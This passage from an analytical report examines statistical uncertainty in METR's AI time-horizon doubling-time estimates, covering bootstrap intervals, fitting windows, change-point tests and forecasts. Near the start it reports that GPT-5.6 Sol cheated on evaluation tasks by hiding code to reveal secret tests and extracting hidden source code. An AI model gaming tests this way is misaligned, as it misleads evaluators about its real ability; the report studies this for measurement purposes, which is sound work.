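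Ordinary least squares requires a specific value for each model, so it can't use "at least 16 hours" directly. Entering 16 hours treats the lower bound as the measurement and will tend to make the slope too flat. Leaving the model out has the same drawback to a greater degree, because a rule that drops models too strong to measure would remove exactly the points that could show a speed-up while keeping any that showed a slowdown. Some regression methods can handle values known only to exceed a limit, but with an interval this wide, it is more informative to refit the slope using values across the whole range.

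GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in June 2026, is even harder to place on the trend because METR (2026) detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run on the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. For example, the model hid code in some intermediate submissions to reveal the task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

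The horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | – |

None of the three is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts would be neutral only if the model cheated equally often on tasks it could and couldn't solve. It also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

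METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to judge one model, but it would be circular to prefer the 11.3 hours because it fits the trend and then use it as evidence for the trend.

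Whether GPT-5.6 Sol enters the fit also depends on the scoring. At 11.3 hours, it is below both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so it sets no record and METR's rule for frontier releases would exclude it. At 71 or 270 hours, it would be the newest and highest point on the chart. The table adds Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol to the series that ends with Claude Opus 4.6, using release dates of 7 April and 26 June 2026 respectively. A week's error in either date would change the results by less than a day.

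| Newest horizons in the fit | Since 2019 | Since 2023 | Since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours | 185 days | 122 days | 96 days |
| Mythos Preview at 8.5 hours | 182 days | 123 days | 102 days |
| Mythos Preview at 16 hours | 180 days | 119 days | 97 days |
| Mythos Preview at 55 hours | 175 days | 111 days | 89 days |
| Mythos Preview at 16 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol at 71 | 171 days | 112 days | 92 days |
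| Mythos Preview at 16 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol at 270 | 167 days | 105 days | 84 days |

Moving Mythos Preview's horizon across its whole interval, a factor of more than six, changes the doubling time since 2019 by only seven days. The doubling time since 2024 changes by 14 days, which is a far larger share because that doubling time is much shorter. Each doubling of Mythos Preview's horizon raises the growth rate by 5.4% in the fit since 2024 and by 1.5% in the fit since 2019, where the early models constrain the slope.

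At the low end of its interval, Mythos Preview would be below Claude Opus 4.6 and would not count as a record either. Applying METR's rule strictly at 8.5 hours would therefore leave the first row unchanged, so the second row is slightly pessimistic.

### Why the long fit keeps getting steeper

Although no single new model moves the long fit far, together they have moved it a good deal. The next table starts with the stitched series up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and adds one release at a time. (The first value is higher than the 212 days above because TH1.1 gives shorter horizons to most of the models of 2023 and 2024.)

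| Last release included | Doubling time since 2019 | Doubling time since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 223 days | 86 days |
| o3 | 213 days | 82 days |
| GPT-5 | 204 days | 86 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 197 days | 94 days |
| GPT-5.2 | 191 days | 97 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 185 days | 96 days |
| Mythos Preview at 16 hours | 180 days | 97 days |

Each release shortens the doubling time fitted to models since 2019 by five to ten days. The doubling time fitted to models since 2024 has, if anything, become longer as releases were added, and it has barely changed since Claude Opus 4.5. The first fit alone might suggest that progress kept speeding up throughout 2025 and early 2026, but the second doesn't support that conclusion.

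The two columns differ because the newest models are far above the line fitted from 2019 but close to the line fitted from 2024. The 2019 line, fitted to the stitched series through November 2025, predicts a horizon of 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 3.3 hours for Mythos Preview. The 2024 line, fitted to releases through the same month, predicts 12.6 and 19.7 hours, and the published values are 12 hours and "at least 16". It overestimates GPT-5.2, at 8.3 hours instead of 6.6. As newer models are added, the slope of the 2019 line is rising toward the faster rate that had already begun in 2024, and it will keep rising as long as that rate continues.

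Claude Opus 4.6 stays above the long line under all of the alternative analyses. Even at 5 hours 20 minutes, its horizon would be twice what that line predicts. Its agreement with the faster line is less robust, because that line's prediction of 12.6 hours is good only if the published value is about right.

An error that affects all the newest models in the same direction could distort the slope more than an error in one of them. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR, relays his colleague Tom Cunningham's concern that METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025 if its estimates of how long tasks take humans are systematically too long or too short. Most of the longer tasks rely on these estimates because they have no measured human times. The author thinks this problem doesn't threaten the long-run doubling time, because the task lengths span a factor of about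 10,000.

The arithmetic supports both of them. Suppose METR has overestimated how long the long tasks take, so badly that the horizons of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are all twice as long as they should be. Halving all five lengthens the doubling time since 2019 from 180 to 192 days, but it lengthens the one since 2024 from 97 to 119 days. That is a bigger change than the one produced by moving Mythos Preview from one end of its interval to the other.

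A milder version of the same error is quite plausible. METR's noise adjustment makes little difference to models before Claude Opus 4.5, but METR guesses that it would lower frontier horizons by about 30%. Lowering the four newest models' horizons by 30% gives a doubling time of 185 days since 2019 and 106 days since 2024.

Mixing corrected and uncorrected horizons matters less. If the March 2026 correction lowered the horizons of o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 by 20%, the doubling time since 2019 would be 182 days instead of 180, and the doubling time since 2024 would be 100 days instead of 97.

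At the start of September 2026, METR had still added no models to its list after Mythos Preview. The longer gap gives the next model more influence on the fitted slope. A model released on 1 October 2026 would have a leverage of 0.35 in the fit since 2024, compared with 0.28 for Mythos Preview in the fit that ends with that model. If the trend since 2024 has continued, the new model's horizon would be several times 16 hours, and METR would need longer tasks to measure it.

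## How are the confidence intervals built, and what do they leave out?

METR gives a 95% confidence interval for its estimate of the doubling time since 2019. Kwa and colleagues estimate 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240, and METR's January 2026 figures for TH1 are 195.8 days, with an interval of 162 to 223. Both intervals come from a bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would vary if someone collected the data again. The analyst draws many new data sets at random from the existing one and repeats the whole calculation on each.

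METR uses a hierarchical bootstrap because its data are nested, with attempts grouped by task and tasks grouped by family. Resampling individual tasks without regard to family would treat a dozen crosswords from the same family as a dozen independent pieces of evidence, making the confidence interval too narrow.

### One draw, step by step

Each draw is "with replacement", which means that an item stays in the pool after it comes up and can come up again.

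1. Draw as many task families as the suite contains. Some come up twice or more, and about 37% don't come up at all.
2. Within each of those families, draw as many tasks as the family contains.
3. For each of those tasks, draw from a model's recorded attempts.
4. Recompute the task weights and fit each model's logistic curve again, which gives it a new time horizon.
5. Fit the straight line through the new horizons and write down the doubling time.
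6. Do all this 10,000 times, sort the doubling times, and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

To see what a draw does, suppose a suite has four families of tasks: two crosswords, one log file to search, three bugs to fix and one language model to train.

| Level | What comes up in this invented draw |
|---|---|
| Families | Bugs, crosswords, bugs again, log file. Model training doesn't come up. |
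| Tasks | From the bugs: first, first and third, then second, third and third. From the crosswords: the second one twice. From the log file: its only task. |
| Attempts | One model passed three of its six attempts at the first bug. Six draws from those attempts happen to give four passes. |

Suppose also that three models, each released 600 days after the last, have horizons of 1, 8 and 64 minutes on the full suite, which is one doubling every 200 days. This draw leaves out the training task, which even the strongest model usually fails. Without that task, the horizons might be 1, 10 and 128 minutes. Going from 1 to 128 minutes takes seven doublings in 1,200 days, so this draw adds a doubling time of 171 days to the list.

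One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR, estimates that the procedure takes about 300,000 logistic fits, mostly for the intervals, and gives this amount of computing as one reason for keeping the curve so simple.

METR now recomputes the weights in step 4 for every draw, but an early version of the code didn't. Kwa and colleagues used this bug as one of the real programming problems for comparing people with models. One of the code's maintainers fixed it in 20 minutes. A contractor worked for 113 minutes and got only partial credit. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 each failed all five attempts.

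### An interval for a new set of tasks

The same kind of resampling produces the interval around a single model's time horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR originally published an interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The author writing for METR explains that 2.5% of the time, the sampled tasks would be hard enough to push the estimate below 1 hour 49 minutes, and admits having no idea whether the true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

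Most of this width comes from the choice of tasks, because variation between attempts at the same task adds little. GPT-5, for example, always passes about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always fails another third, so redrawing its attempts at those tasks changes nothing. METR's move to new evaluation software provided something close to a direct test. METR reran five models on the old tasks, and their horizons changed by between 5% and 35%, partly because of the new software. The published intervals are wider, reaching about a factor of two in each direction.

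The intervals are therefore a poor guide to comparisons on the same tasks. On the old tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes with the old software and 78 minutes with the new, and the two intervals overlap almost completely. Yet a task-by-task comparison by METR found that o3 did significantly better with the old software.

The doubling time since 2023 is 131 days under TH1.1, just inside TH1's interval of 129 to 211 days. But as METR points out, that interval describes the variation expected with an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites share most of their tasks, so the change in the estimate is larger than chance in the choice of tasks would usually produce.

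The bootstrap resamples only the task families METR already has, so it simulates only new tasks from the same source. If the tasks added for TH1.1 have a different spread of difficulty, as METR suspects, intervals calculated from the old suite could not have accounted for that.

### Do the errors of different models cancel?

Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope than in any one horizon, because an easy or hard sample of tasks shifts all the horizons in the same direction. If a sample doubles every horizon, GPT-2 goes from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds and Claude Opus 4.5 from 289 to 578 minutes. Each base-2 logarithm rises by 1, so the fitted line moves up but its slope stays the same.

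The same reasoning applies to some errors in the human times. The METR author estimates that using the ordinary mean of people's times instead of the geometric mean would raise the averages by about 25%. If every task's average rose by that much, every horizon would be about 25% longer and the doubling time would not change.

The size of this effect depends on how much of the error the models share. Across tasks, two models' success rates have an average correlation of about 0.7, but much of that arises because all models do better on short tasks. Kwa and colleagues therefore also measured how far each success rate departs from the rate predicted from the task's length and the model's horizon. These departures have an average correlation of only 0.38.

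Errors with a correlation of 0.38 would only partly cancel when two models are compared. If each model's horizon is uncertain by a factor of two, their ratio would be uncertain by a factor of 2.2, compared with 2.7 if the errors were unrelated. This estimate is rough because each model makes only a handful of attempts per task, so chance lowers the measured correlation, and because models of similar strength probably have more in common than the average pair. But it fits the later remark, written for METR, that error bars for comparisons between models are "a bit smaller".

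The fit since 2019 has a bigger problem, because the horizons at the two ends of the series depend on different tasks. GPT-2 is assumed to score zero on the longer tasks, whichever of them are drawn, while METR found that dropping SWAA changes the later models' horizons by less than 10%. An easy sample of SWAA families therefore lengthens the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 but leaves Claude Opus 4.5's almost unchanged. An easy sample of HCAST families lengthens Claude Opus 4.5's horizon and leaves the other two almost unchanged. A typical draw also includes only about three of the five SWAA families.

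This can change the slope fitted to the 17 frontier releases on TH1, for which METR published an interval. A fit to the rounded horizons gives a doubling time of 196 days, the same as METR's fit. Doubling the horizons of the 14 releases from GPT-4 onwards, while leaving the three oldest unchanged, shortens the doubling time to 179 days, and halving those 14 horizons instead lengthens it to 217 days.

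The next table assumes that every horizon has a 95% confidence interval from half to twice its estimate, and varies only the correlation between the errors.

| How the errors go together | 95% range for the doubling time |
|---|---|
| All 17 releases share one error | 196 days throughout |
| Each release has its own error | 183 to 210 days |
| The three oldest share one error and the 14 later ones share another | 172 to 227 days |
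| METR's published bootstrap | 162 to 223 days |

Errors shared by neighbouring models distort the long fit more than separate errors do. Separate errors in GPT-2 and GPT-3 partly average out, but a shared error moves both points in the same direction and tilts the line. METR's interval is more than twice as wide as the range for separate errors and close to the range for two groups. The correlation between models therefore probably makes the slope since 2019 less certain, and at best leaves its uncertainty unchanged.

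METR is still right to trust the slope more than a single horizon, mainly because an error of one doubling at either end is small compared with nearly 13 doublings of growth. The argument from shared errors is stronger for fits that start in 2023, because all the models' horizon estimates in those fits depend on the same long tasks.

METR's descriptions of the bootstrap don't make clear whether all the models share the same draws of tasks. METR's 2026 account says that it resamples independently for each model. If each model had its own draw, an easy sample could no longer lengthen all the horizons together, and the interval should look like the one for separate errors. With separate draws, the interval would be as wide as the published one only if GPT-2's horizon were uncertain by more than a factor of ten in each direction. It seems more likely that the models share the draws used for the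 doubling time, as the paper's argument requires, and that "independently" refers to the intervals for single horizons.

The published interval is also lopsided, ranging from growth 12% slower than the estimate to 21% faster. This is probably because the suite has few very easy or very long tasks. In some draws, the shortage of long tasks can make a strong model's estimated horizon extremely long, or the shortage of easy tasks can make GPT-2's extremely short, and either result makes the fitted line steeper.

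### What stays the same in every draw

All 10,000 lines are fitted to the same releases on the same dates. A draw can change GPT-2's horizon, but it can't leave GPT-2 out or give it a later release date.

Every task also keeps the same length in human time in every draw. METR lists noise in these lengths as a source of uncertainty that the current method doesn't include. Random errors in single tasks should mostly average out, but a systematic error in a whole group of tasks does not, and resampling can't reveal it because every copy of every task in the group carries the same error. For example, adding five seconds of overhead to every SWAA task would lengthen the doubling time by 23 days, but none of the 10,000 draws includes that overhead.

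The rules for turning attempts into horizons are also fixed. They include the logistic curve, which matters most for the newest models, and the assumption that a model never passes a task by guessing. Kwa and colleagues judge that guessing affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and doesn't meaningfully change the results.

The pass marks used to convert graded scores into passes and fails can matter more. When Kwa and colleagues used the graded scores directly, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon rose from about one hour to nearly two. They think this overstates recent models' horizons, because on most tasks averaging half marks is easier than matching human performance half the time. Using graded scores probably also makes the slope too steep, because longer tasks are more likely to have them.

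Finally, every draw ends with a straight line, so if growth sped up, the interval shows only how well METR knows the average rate.

### METR's sensitivity analysis

In a separate analysis, Kwa and colleagues varied some of these fixed choices and measured the effect on the date when the extended trend line reaches a horizon of one working month. They resampled the models as well as the tasks, added random noise to the human times, and changed the weighting of tasks, the penalty on steep curves and the type of regression.

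The resulting 80% interval is about two years wide, around mid-2029, though the paper's introduction gives a wider range, from mid-2028 to mid-2031. The choices of weighting, penalty and regression made little difference. According to the author writing for METR, noise in the human times also made little difference, but this noise was independent for each task, not an error shared by all the long tasks.

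The next table uses the 12 releases in the paper's fit to show how much some changes of this kind matter. In the second row, the line pivots around the centre of the data.

| Change | Date of a one-month horizon |
|---|---|
| None | July 2029 |
| Doubling time at either end of METR's interval (166 or 240 days) | May 2028 or July 2030 |
| All horizons twice as long or half as long | December 2028 or February 2030 |
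| o3 left out | October 2029 |
| GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 left out | December 2028 |

The last row helps to explain why resampling the models seemed to make fairly little difference. Drawing 12 releases with replacement from the original 12 omits GPT-2 in 35% of samples and all three of the oldest models in 3%. On the paper's data, losing all three makes the date only seven months earlier, because the later releases had a doubling time of 184 days, close to the overall 207.

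That reassurance doesn't apply to the stitched series, which METR published after this analysis. Without its three oldest models, the series has 11 releases, all since 2023, with a doubling time of 130 days, and the one-month date moves from April 2029 to October 2027. About 3.4% of resamples of the full 14 releases would miss all three, more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts off at each end. If METR resampled models on this series, the lower end of its interval would therefore be somewhere near 130 days, far below the 162 days it gets from resampling tasks on TH1.

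Kwa and colleagues ran several other checks on a slightly different version of their analysis. They took the best or the worst human time for each task instead of the average, left out RE-Bench, and replaced release dates with estimated training dates. They describe the results as largely robust to these changes.

### The textbook interval

A statistics textbook would calculate the interval without going back to the tasks at all. It would take the horizons as given and estimate the uncertainty from how far they scatter around the line:

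$$b \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{S_{xx}}}$$

As before, $s$ is the typical scatter and $S_{xx}$ measures the spread of the dates. The multiplier $t$ depends on the number of releases and is 2.13 for 17 releases. On TH1, $\sqrt{S_{xx}}$ is 2,829 days and $s$ is 0.59 doublings, so a typical release is off the line by a factor of 1.5. The interval for the slope is then 0.00511 ± 0.00045 doublings per day, which gives a doubling time of 180 to 215 days.

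| Series | Releases | Doubling time | Textbook interval | METR's bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's fit, up to o3 | 12 | 207 days | 185 to 233 days | 166 to 240 days |
| TH1, up to Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 196 days | 180 to 215 days | 162 to 223 days |
| Stitched series | 14 | 197 days | 168 to 237 days | not published |

In both cases where METR published an interval, the textbook interval is narrower than the bootstrap one. The two methods are sensitive to different errors. If the horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were all twice as long as they should be, the fitted line would tilt toward them, and the textbook interval would hardly change because the points would lie about as close to the line as before. The bootstrap allows for some errors of this kind because it resamples the SWAA tasks, which changes the three horizons.

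The bootstrap has the opposite weakness. It leaves out the scatter of releases around the trend line, which the textbook interval includes. If METR had tens of thousands of tasks, every draw would give nearly the same horizons and the interval would shrink almost to a single value. But releases would still scatter around the line, because some models really are better than the trend and others worse, and a different set of releases would give a different slope.

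We can roughly combine the two by treating them as separate sources of error and adding their squares. For TH1 this gives an interval of about 160 to 230 days, which is probably too wide because it counts some measurement error twice. Even so, it is only slightly wider than METR's own interval, so ignoring the scatter of releases makes little difference for TH1.

On the stitched series, the doubling time is within a day of TH1's, but the textbook interval is twice as wide, at 69 days instead of 34, because the typical scatter rises from 0.59 to 1.04 doublings. The line accounts for 93% of the variation, down from 98%, and METR describes the new fit as slightly less linear.

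However, much of the extra scatter follows a pattern, with the early and late releases above the line and the middle ones below it. The textbook formula assumes that each release falls above or below the line independently of its neighbours. If the points follow a curve, the formula treats the curvature as noise, and its range of 168 to 237 days does not describe how fast horizons are growing now.

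## How much do the doubling time and its interval change with the fitting window?

METR publishes doubling times for three fitting windows, and the choice of window changes the result far more than any single release does. The table lists the fits METR published with TH1.1 in January 2026. The last column gives the width of each interval divided by the estimate.

| Window | Series | Doubling time | 95% interval | Width relative to the estimate |
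|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years since 2019 | TH1 | 195.8 days | 162 to 223 days | 31% |
| All years since 2019 | Stitched | 196.5 days | not published | – |
| Since 2023 | TH1 | 165.3 days | 129 to 211 days | 50% |
| Since 2023 | TH1.1 | 130.8 days | 107 to 161 days | 41% |
| Since 2024 | TH1 | 108.9 days | not published | – |
| Since 2024 | TH1.1 | 88.6 days | not published | – |

Horizons grow 3.6-fold in a year if they double every 196.5 days, sevenfold if they double every 130.8 days, and 17-fold if they double every 88.6 days.

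On TH1, starting the fit in 2023 instead of 2019 makes the interval 1.6 times as wide relative to the estimated doubling time. The TH1.1 interval since 2023 is narrower, but relative to the estimate it is still about a third wider than the all-years interval. It spans fewer days (54 compared with 61) only because the doubling time is shorter.

The doubling time fitted to models released since 2023 is 131 days, which is outside the interval for all years. The fit since 2024 gives 89 days, which is outside the interval for the fit since 2023. Part of the gap arises because TH1.1 gives the GPT-4 versions lower horizons than TH1 does, but on TH1 the estimate since 2024 is also outside the interval for the fit since 2023.

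### Why a short window makes the slope less certain

The slope's standard error, $s/\sqrt{S_{xx}}$, depends on the scatter around the line, $s$, and the spread of the release dates, $S_{xx}$. In the stitched series $S_{xx}$ is 52 square years. It falls to 6 without the three oldest models, and to 2.1 if the two GPT-4 versions are also removed. With the same scatter, the slope since 2024 would be five times as uncertain as the slope since 2019. The slope since 2024 is also twice as steep, so its uncertainty relative to the estimate would be 2.4 times as large.

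The scatter doesn't stay the same, however. The next table comes from refitting the stitched series, ending with Claude Opus 4.5, in each window.

| Window | Releases | $S_{xx}$ in square years | Typical distance from the line | Doubling time | Textbook interval | Doubling time if Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 14 | 52 | factor of 2.1 | 197 days | 168 to 237 days | 201 days |
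| Since 2023 | 11 | 6.0 | factor of 1.7 | 130 days | 103 to 175 days | 139 days |
| Since 2024 | 9 | 2.1 | factor of 1.3 | 94 days | 82 to 111 days | 105 days |

The refit to models released since 2024 gives a doubling time of 94 days, five more than METR's own figure. Rounding in the horizons can't explain a difference that large, so METR may have used a slightly different set of models.

The textbook interval is narrowest in the shortest window. When the start of the window moves from 2023 to 2024, $\sqrt{S_{xx}}$ falls by 41%, which makes the slope less certain, but the scatter falls by 54%, which more than offsets this. The scatter falls because the shorter window leaves out the first GPT-4 and most of the standstill that followed it, and the remaining nine releases lie close to a straight line.

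That closeness suggests the trend has been fairly straight since 2024, but it doesn't make the horizons at either end more accurate. The average date in this fit is 8 January 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 came out 320 days later and has a leverage of 0.48, while GPT-4o came out 240 days earlier and has a leverage of 0.32. Leaving out GPT-4o lengthens the doubling time from 94 to 100 days, and leaving out Claude Opus 4.5 shortens it to 86. Leaving out any other release changes it by at most two days.

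If GPT-4o's true horizon were twice its estimate and Claude Opus 4.5's were half its estimate, the doubling time since 2024 would be 116 days. If both errors went the other way, it would be 79 days. Across the same two cases, the doubling time since 2019 would vary only from 194 to 200 days.

METR hasn't published an interval for the doubling time since 2024, but we can roughly estimate one. If every horizon had its own error of up to a factor of two, the doubling time would range from 113 to 152 days since 2023 and from 80 to 114 days since 2024. METR's bootstrap interval since 2023 is 1.4 times as wide as the first range. Widening the second range in the same proportion gives about 75 to 120 days, which is a reasonable guide to the precision of the 89-day figure, provided that 2024 is the right place to start.

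### The starting year is a choice too

No published interval accounts for the choice of starting year, because METR fixes the window before resampling. The next table shows how the doubling time of the stitched series changes as releases are removed one at a time, starting with the oldest.

| First release in the fit | Releases | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 | 197 days |
| GPT-3 | 13 | 179 days |
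| GPT-3.5 | 12 | 147 days |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 11 | 130 days |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 10 | 103 days |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 94 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | 8 | 100 days |
| o1-preview | 7 | 100 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 6 | 101 days |
| o1 | 5 | 112 days |

The doubling time falls by half as the start of the fitting window moves from GPT-2 to GPT-4o, then stays between 94 and 101 days for the next few starting points. It therefore depends heavily on whether the fit includes models from before 2024, and only slightly on the starting month within 2024.

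Other choices in the analysis affect the doubling time less than the fitting window does. Moving METR's starting year from 2019 to 2024 shortens its doubling time by 55%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through to the doubling time, which changed by less than 10% in every variation.

Starting in 2024 also gives the fastest growth of any window in the table. GPT-4o had a short horizon for its date, and a low first point makes the fitted line steeper. METR presumably chose 1 January for convenience, not to get this result. But anyone who chooses a start date after looking at the chart will tend to pick the place where the points begin to climb, often just after an unlucky or disappointing release. Even if growth were constant, some stretches would look fast by chance, and a standard error calculated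 after picking one would not account for the search.

The comparison period can mislead in the same way. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found progress at Anthropic, measured on the company's own benchmark index, had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR cautioned that growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. The GPT-4 standstill similarly makes later growth in time horizons look faster by comparison.

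METR has used different windows for different purposes. Its paper gives the long trend as the main result, whereas its July 2025 comparison of domains described software horizons as doubling about every four months since 2024. Kwa and colleagues say they have low confidence in the 2024 to 2025 trend because it is based on only seven frontier models. The stitched series now has nine in that window, and adding GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview makes 12.

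### What a change-point test requires

Kwa and colleagues recommend a change-point analysis for future work. It would estimate when the slope changed, if it did, and test whether random scatter around a single straight line would often produce an apparent change that large.

A test for a change in trend has to account for the search for the date of the change. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026), a paper on climate statistics, describes a standard test of this kind by the econometrician Donald Andrews. For every date except those near the ends of the series, the analyst fits separate lines before and after the date and computes an F statistic, which measures how much they improve on the fit of a single line. The test uses the largest F, and its threshold must come from the distribution of such maxima, because the largest of many F statistics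 tends to be high even when the trend hasn't changed.

A test also needs enough data on both sides of the break. *The kinematics of global warming* (2026) uses monthly temperatures and requires at least 60 observations on each side. METR's stitched series has only 14 releases, five of them from before 2024. The standard thresholds for Andrews's test rely on large samples, so an analyst would need to simulate thresholds for a series this short.

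Even a clear rejection of the straight line doesn't establish a break. The paper on supralinear trends proves that, with enough data, Andrews's test will also reject a straight line if the true trend is a smooth upward curve. If an analyst chooses a break, the usual interval for the later slope treats the break date as known. *The kinematics of global warming* notes this about its own intervals, and it also applies to the interval for a doubling time "since 2024".

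For time horizons, the test should also account for the errors that models share. One way would be to repeat the whole search inside METR's bootstrap, drawing a new sample of tasks each time, recomputing the horizons and finding the best break again. None of the published checks does this.

### What the checks so far have found

Two forum posts fitted lines with a break to METR's frontier models and assessed the fits using information criteria, which reward a close fit and penalise each extra parameter. *I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations* found that two joined segments scored better than a straight line or a quadratic curve, with the break in March 2024 for 50% horizons and April 2024 for 80% horizons.

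*I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* also found that two segments scored better, and repeated the comparison several thousand times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the points. A commenter with experience of the method warned that the break date would be unstable. The median break date across these runs was late April 2024, and the middle half of the dates ran from February to May 2024, but in one run in 20 the break came at or before the start of 2023. Another commenter thought the information criterion was arbitrary and proposed starting from explicit prior odds instead. Searching for the break date also gives a curve more freedom than an ordinary extra parameter does, so these scores probably favour the break somewhat too much.

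Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) avoided part of this problem by testing forecasts. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the TH1.1 horizons since 2023, using only releases up to a cutoff date, and measured how well each curve predicted the next six months. It repeated this with later cutoffs, and did the same for three other measures of capability. A straight line predicted the data less well than faster-growing curves on METR's horizons and on two of the other measures.

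Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, ranked best on those three measures, with the line for reasoning models rising two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a precise growth rate. It describes its ranking method as approximate and not a formal statistical test. The fourth measure, a coding benchmark with little data from before reasoning models, showed no acceleration.

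A simple hinge shows how strong the bend is in the stitched series. The horizon follows one slope before the date $\tau$ and another after it, and the two lines meet at $\tau$:

$$\log_2 h_i = a + b_1 x_i + b_2\,(x_i-\tau)^+ + e_i$$

The term $(x_i-\tau)^+$ is zero before the break and counts the days after it, so the slope is $b_1$ before the break and $b_1+b_2$ afterwards. The best value of $\tau$ is in mid-May 2024, when GPT-4o was released. The doubling time falls from 255 days before the break to 94 days after it.

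The table compares how closely the hinge, a straight line and a quadratic curve fit the same 14 releases on both sets of horizons. Each number is the sum of squared gaps between the points and the fitted curve, in squared doublings, so a smaller number means a closer fit.

| Curve | Stitched series | TH1 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 13.1 | 5.0 |
| Quadratic | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| Hinge in May 2024 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

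In the stitched series, the F statistic for the change of slope is 79. If someone had named May 2024 in advance, and the releases scattered independently around a straight line, the probability of a value this large would be about two in a million. Searching for the date raises that probability, but even a thousandfold increase would bring it to only about 0.2%.

The scatter isn't independent, so these probabilities are too small. But plausible shared errors don't remove the bend. If we divide the horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 by ten, the doubling time still falls from 167 to 94 days. If we instead multiply the horizons of both GPT-4 versions and GPT-4o by two, it falls from 237 to 109 days.

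The size and sharpness of the bend are much less certain. On TH1, the doubling time falls only from 226 to 125 days, and the smooth quadratic fits almost as well as the hinge. In the stitched series, break dates from the end of December 2023 to early August 2024 fit nearly as well as May, and the doubling time after the break varies from 105 to 88 days depending on the date chosen. On TH1, the plausible dates run from before November 2023 to after October 2024. This wide range could help explain why Epoch AI had earlier dated the change in METR's series to October 2024. If each doubling of the horizon between a few minutes and half an hour takes little improvement, as Nguyen and Fithian found, some of the rapid growth just after the break reflects the scale of the tasks.

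Other measures give some support for a change in 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines results from many benchmarks, found a break in April 2024, with growth 1.95 times as fast afterwards, just short of its twofold threshold for detection. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* objects that agreement between such an index and METR's horizons may come from a shared measurement artefact, since both depend on benchmarks that people design with current models in mind. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than two independent measurements would be, but it makes it less likely that the apparent change comes from a fault peculiar to METR's tasks.

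### Is growth still speeding up?

Faster growth since 2024 doesn't imply that the rate is still rising. Jonas Moss looked for continuing acceleration in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), using TH1.1 results up to GPT-5.2. Instead of calculating horizons first and fitting a line afterwards, he estimated tasks, models and trend together:

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(d_i(\alpha_j-\theta_i)\big), \qquad \theta_i = c + k\log t_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \alpha_j = g(x_j)+u_j$$

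As in Nguyen and Fithian's item-response model, $\alpha_j$ is the ability of model $j$, $\theta_i$ is the difficulty of task $i$, and $t_i$ is the time people take to do that task. The term $\varepsilon_i$ lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and $d_i$ describes how sharply task $i$ separates strong models from weak ones. Ability follows a trend $g$ in the release date $x_j$, with a deviation $u_j$ for each model because models released on the same day can differ in ability.

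The method is Bayesian, so it starts with a rough range of plausible values for every unknown and narrows those ranges using the data. Moss tried four shapes for $g$: a straight line, which gives a constant doubling time; a quadratic, which speeds up; a power law, which can speed up or slow down; and a saturating curve, which eventually levels off. When tested on how well they predict results left out of the fit, the four shapes had scores that differed by at most about six points, which Moss treats as no meaningful difference.

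The forecasts are much further apart. The table gives Moss's mean forecast dates for reaching two 50% horizons, with 95% credible intervals (the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals).

| Trend in ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
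| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The straight-line and quadratic fits give dates ten months apart for reaching a one-month horizon, and more than two and a half years apart for reaching 125 years, a threshold used in some AI forecasts. Moss warns that all the intervals are too narrow because he treated the human times as exact.

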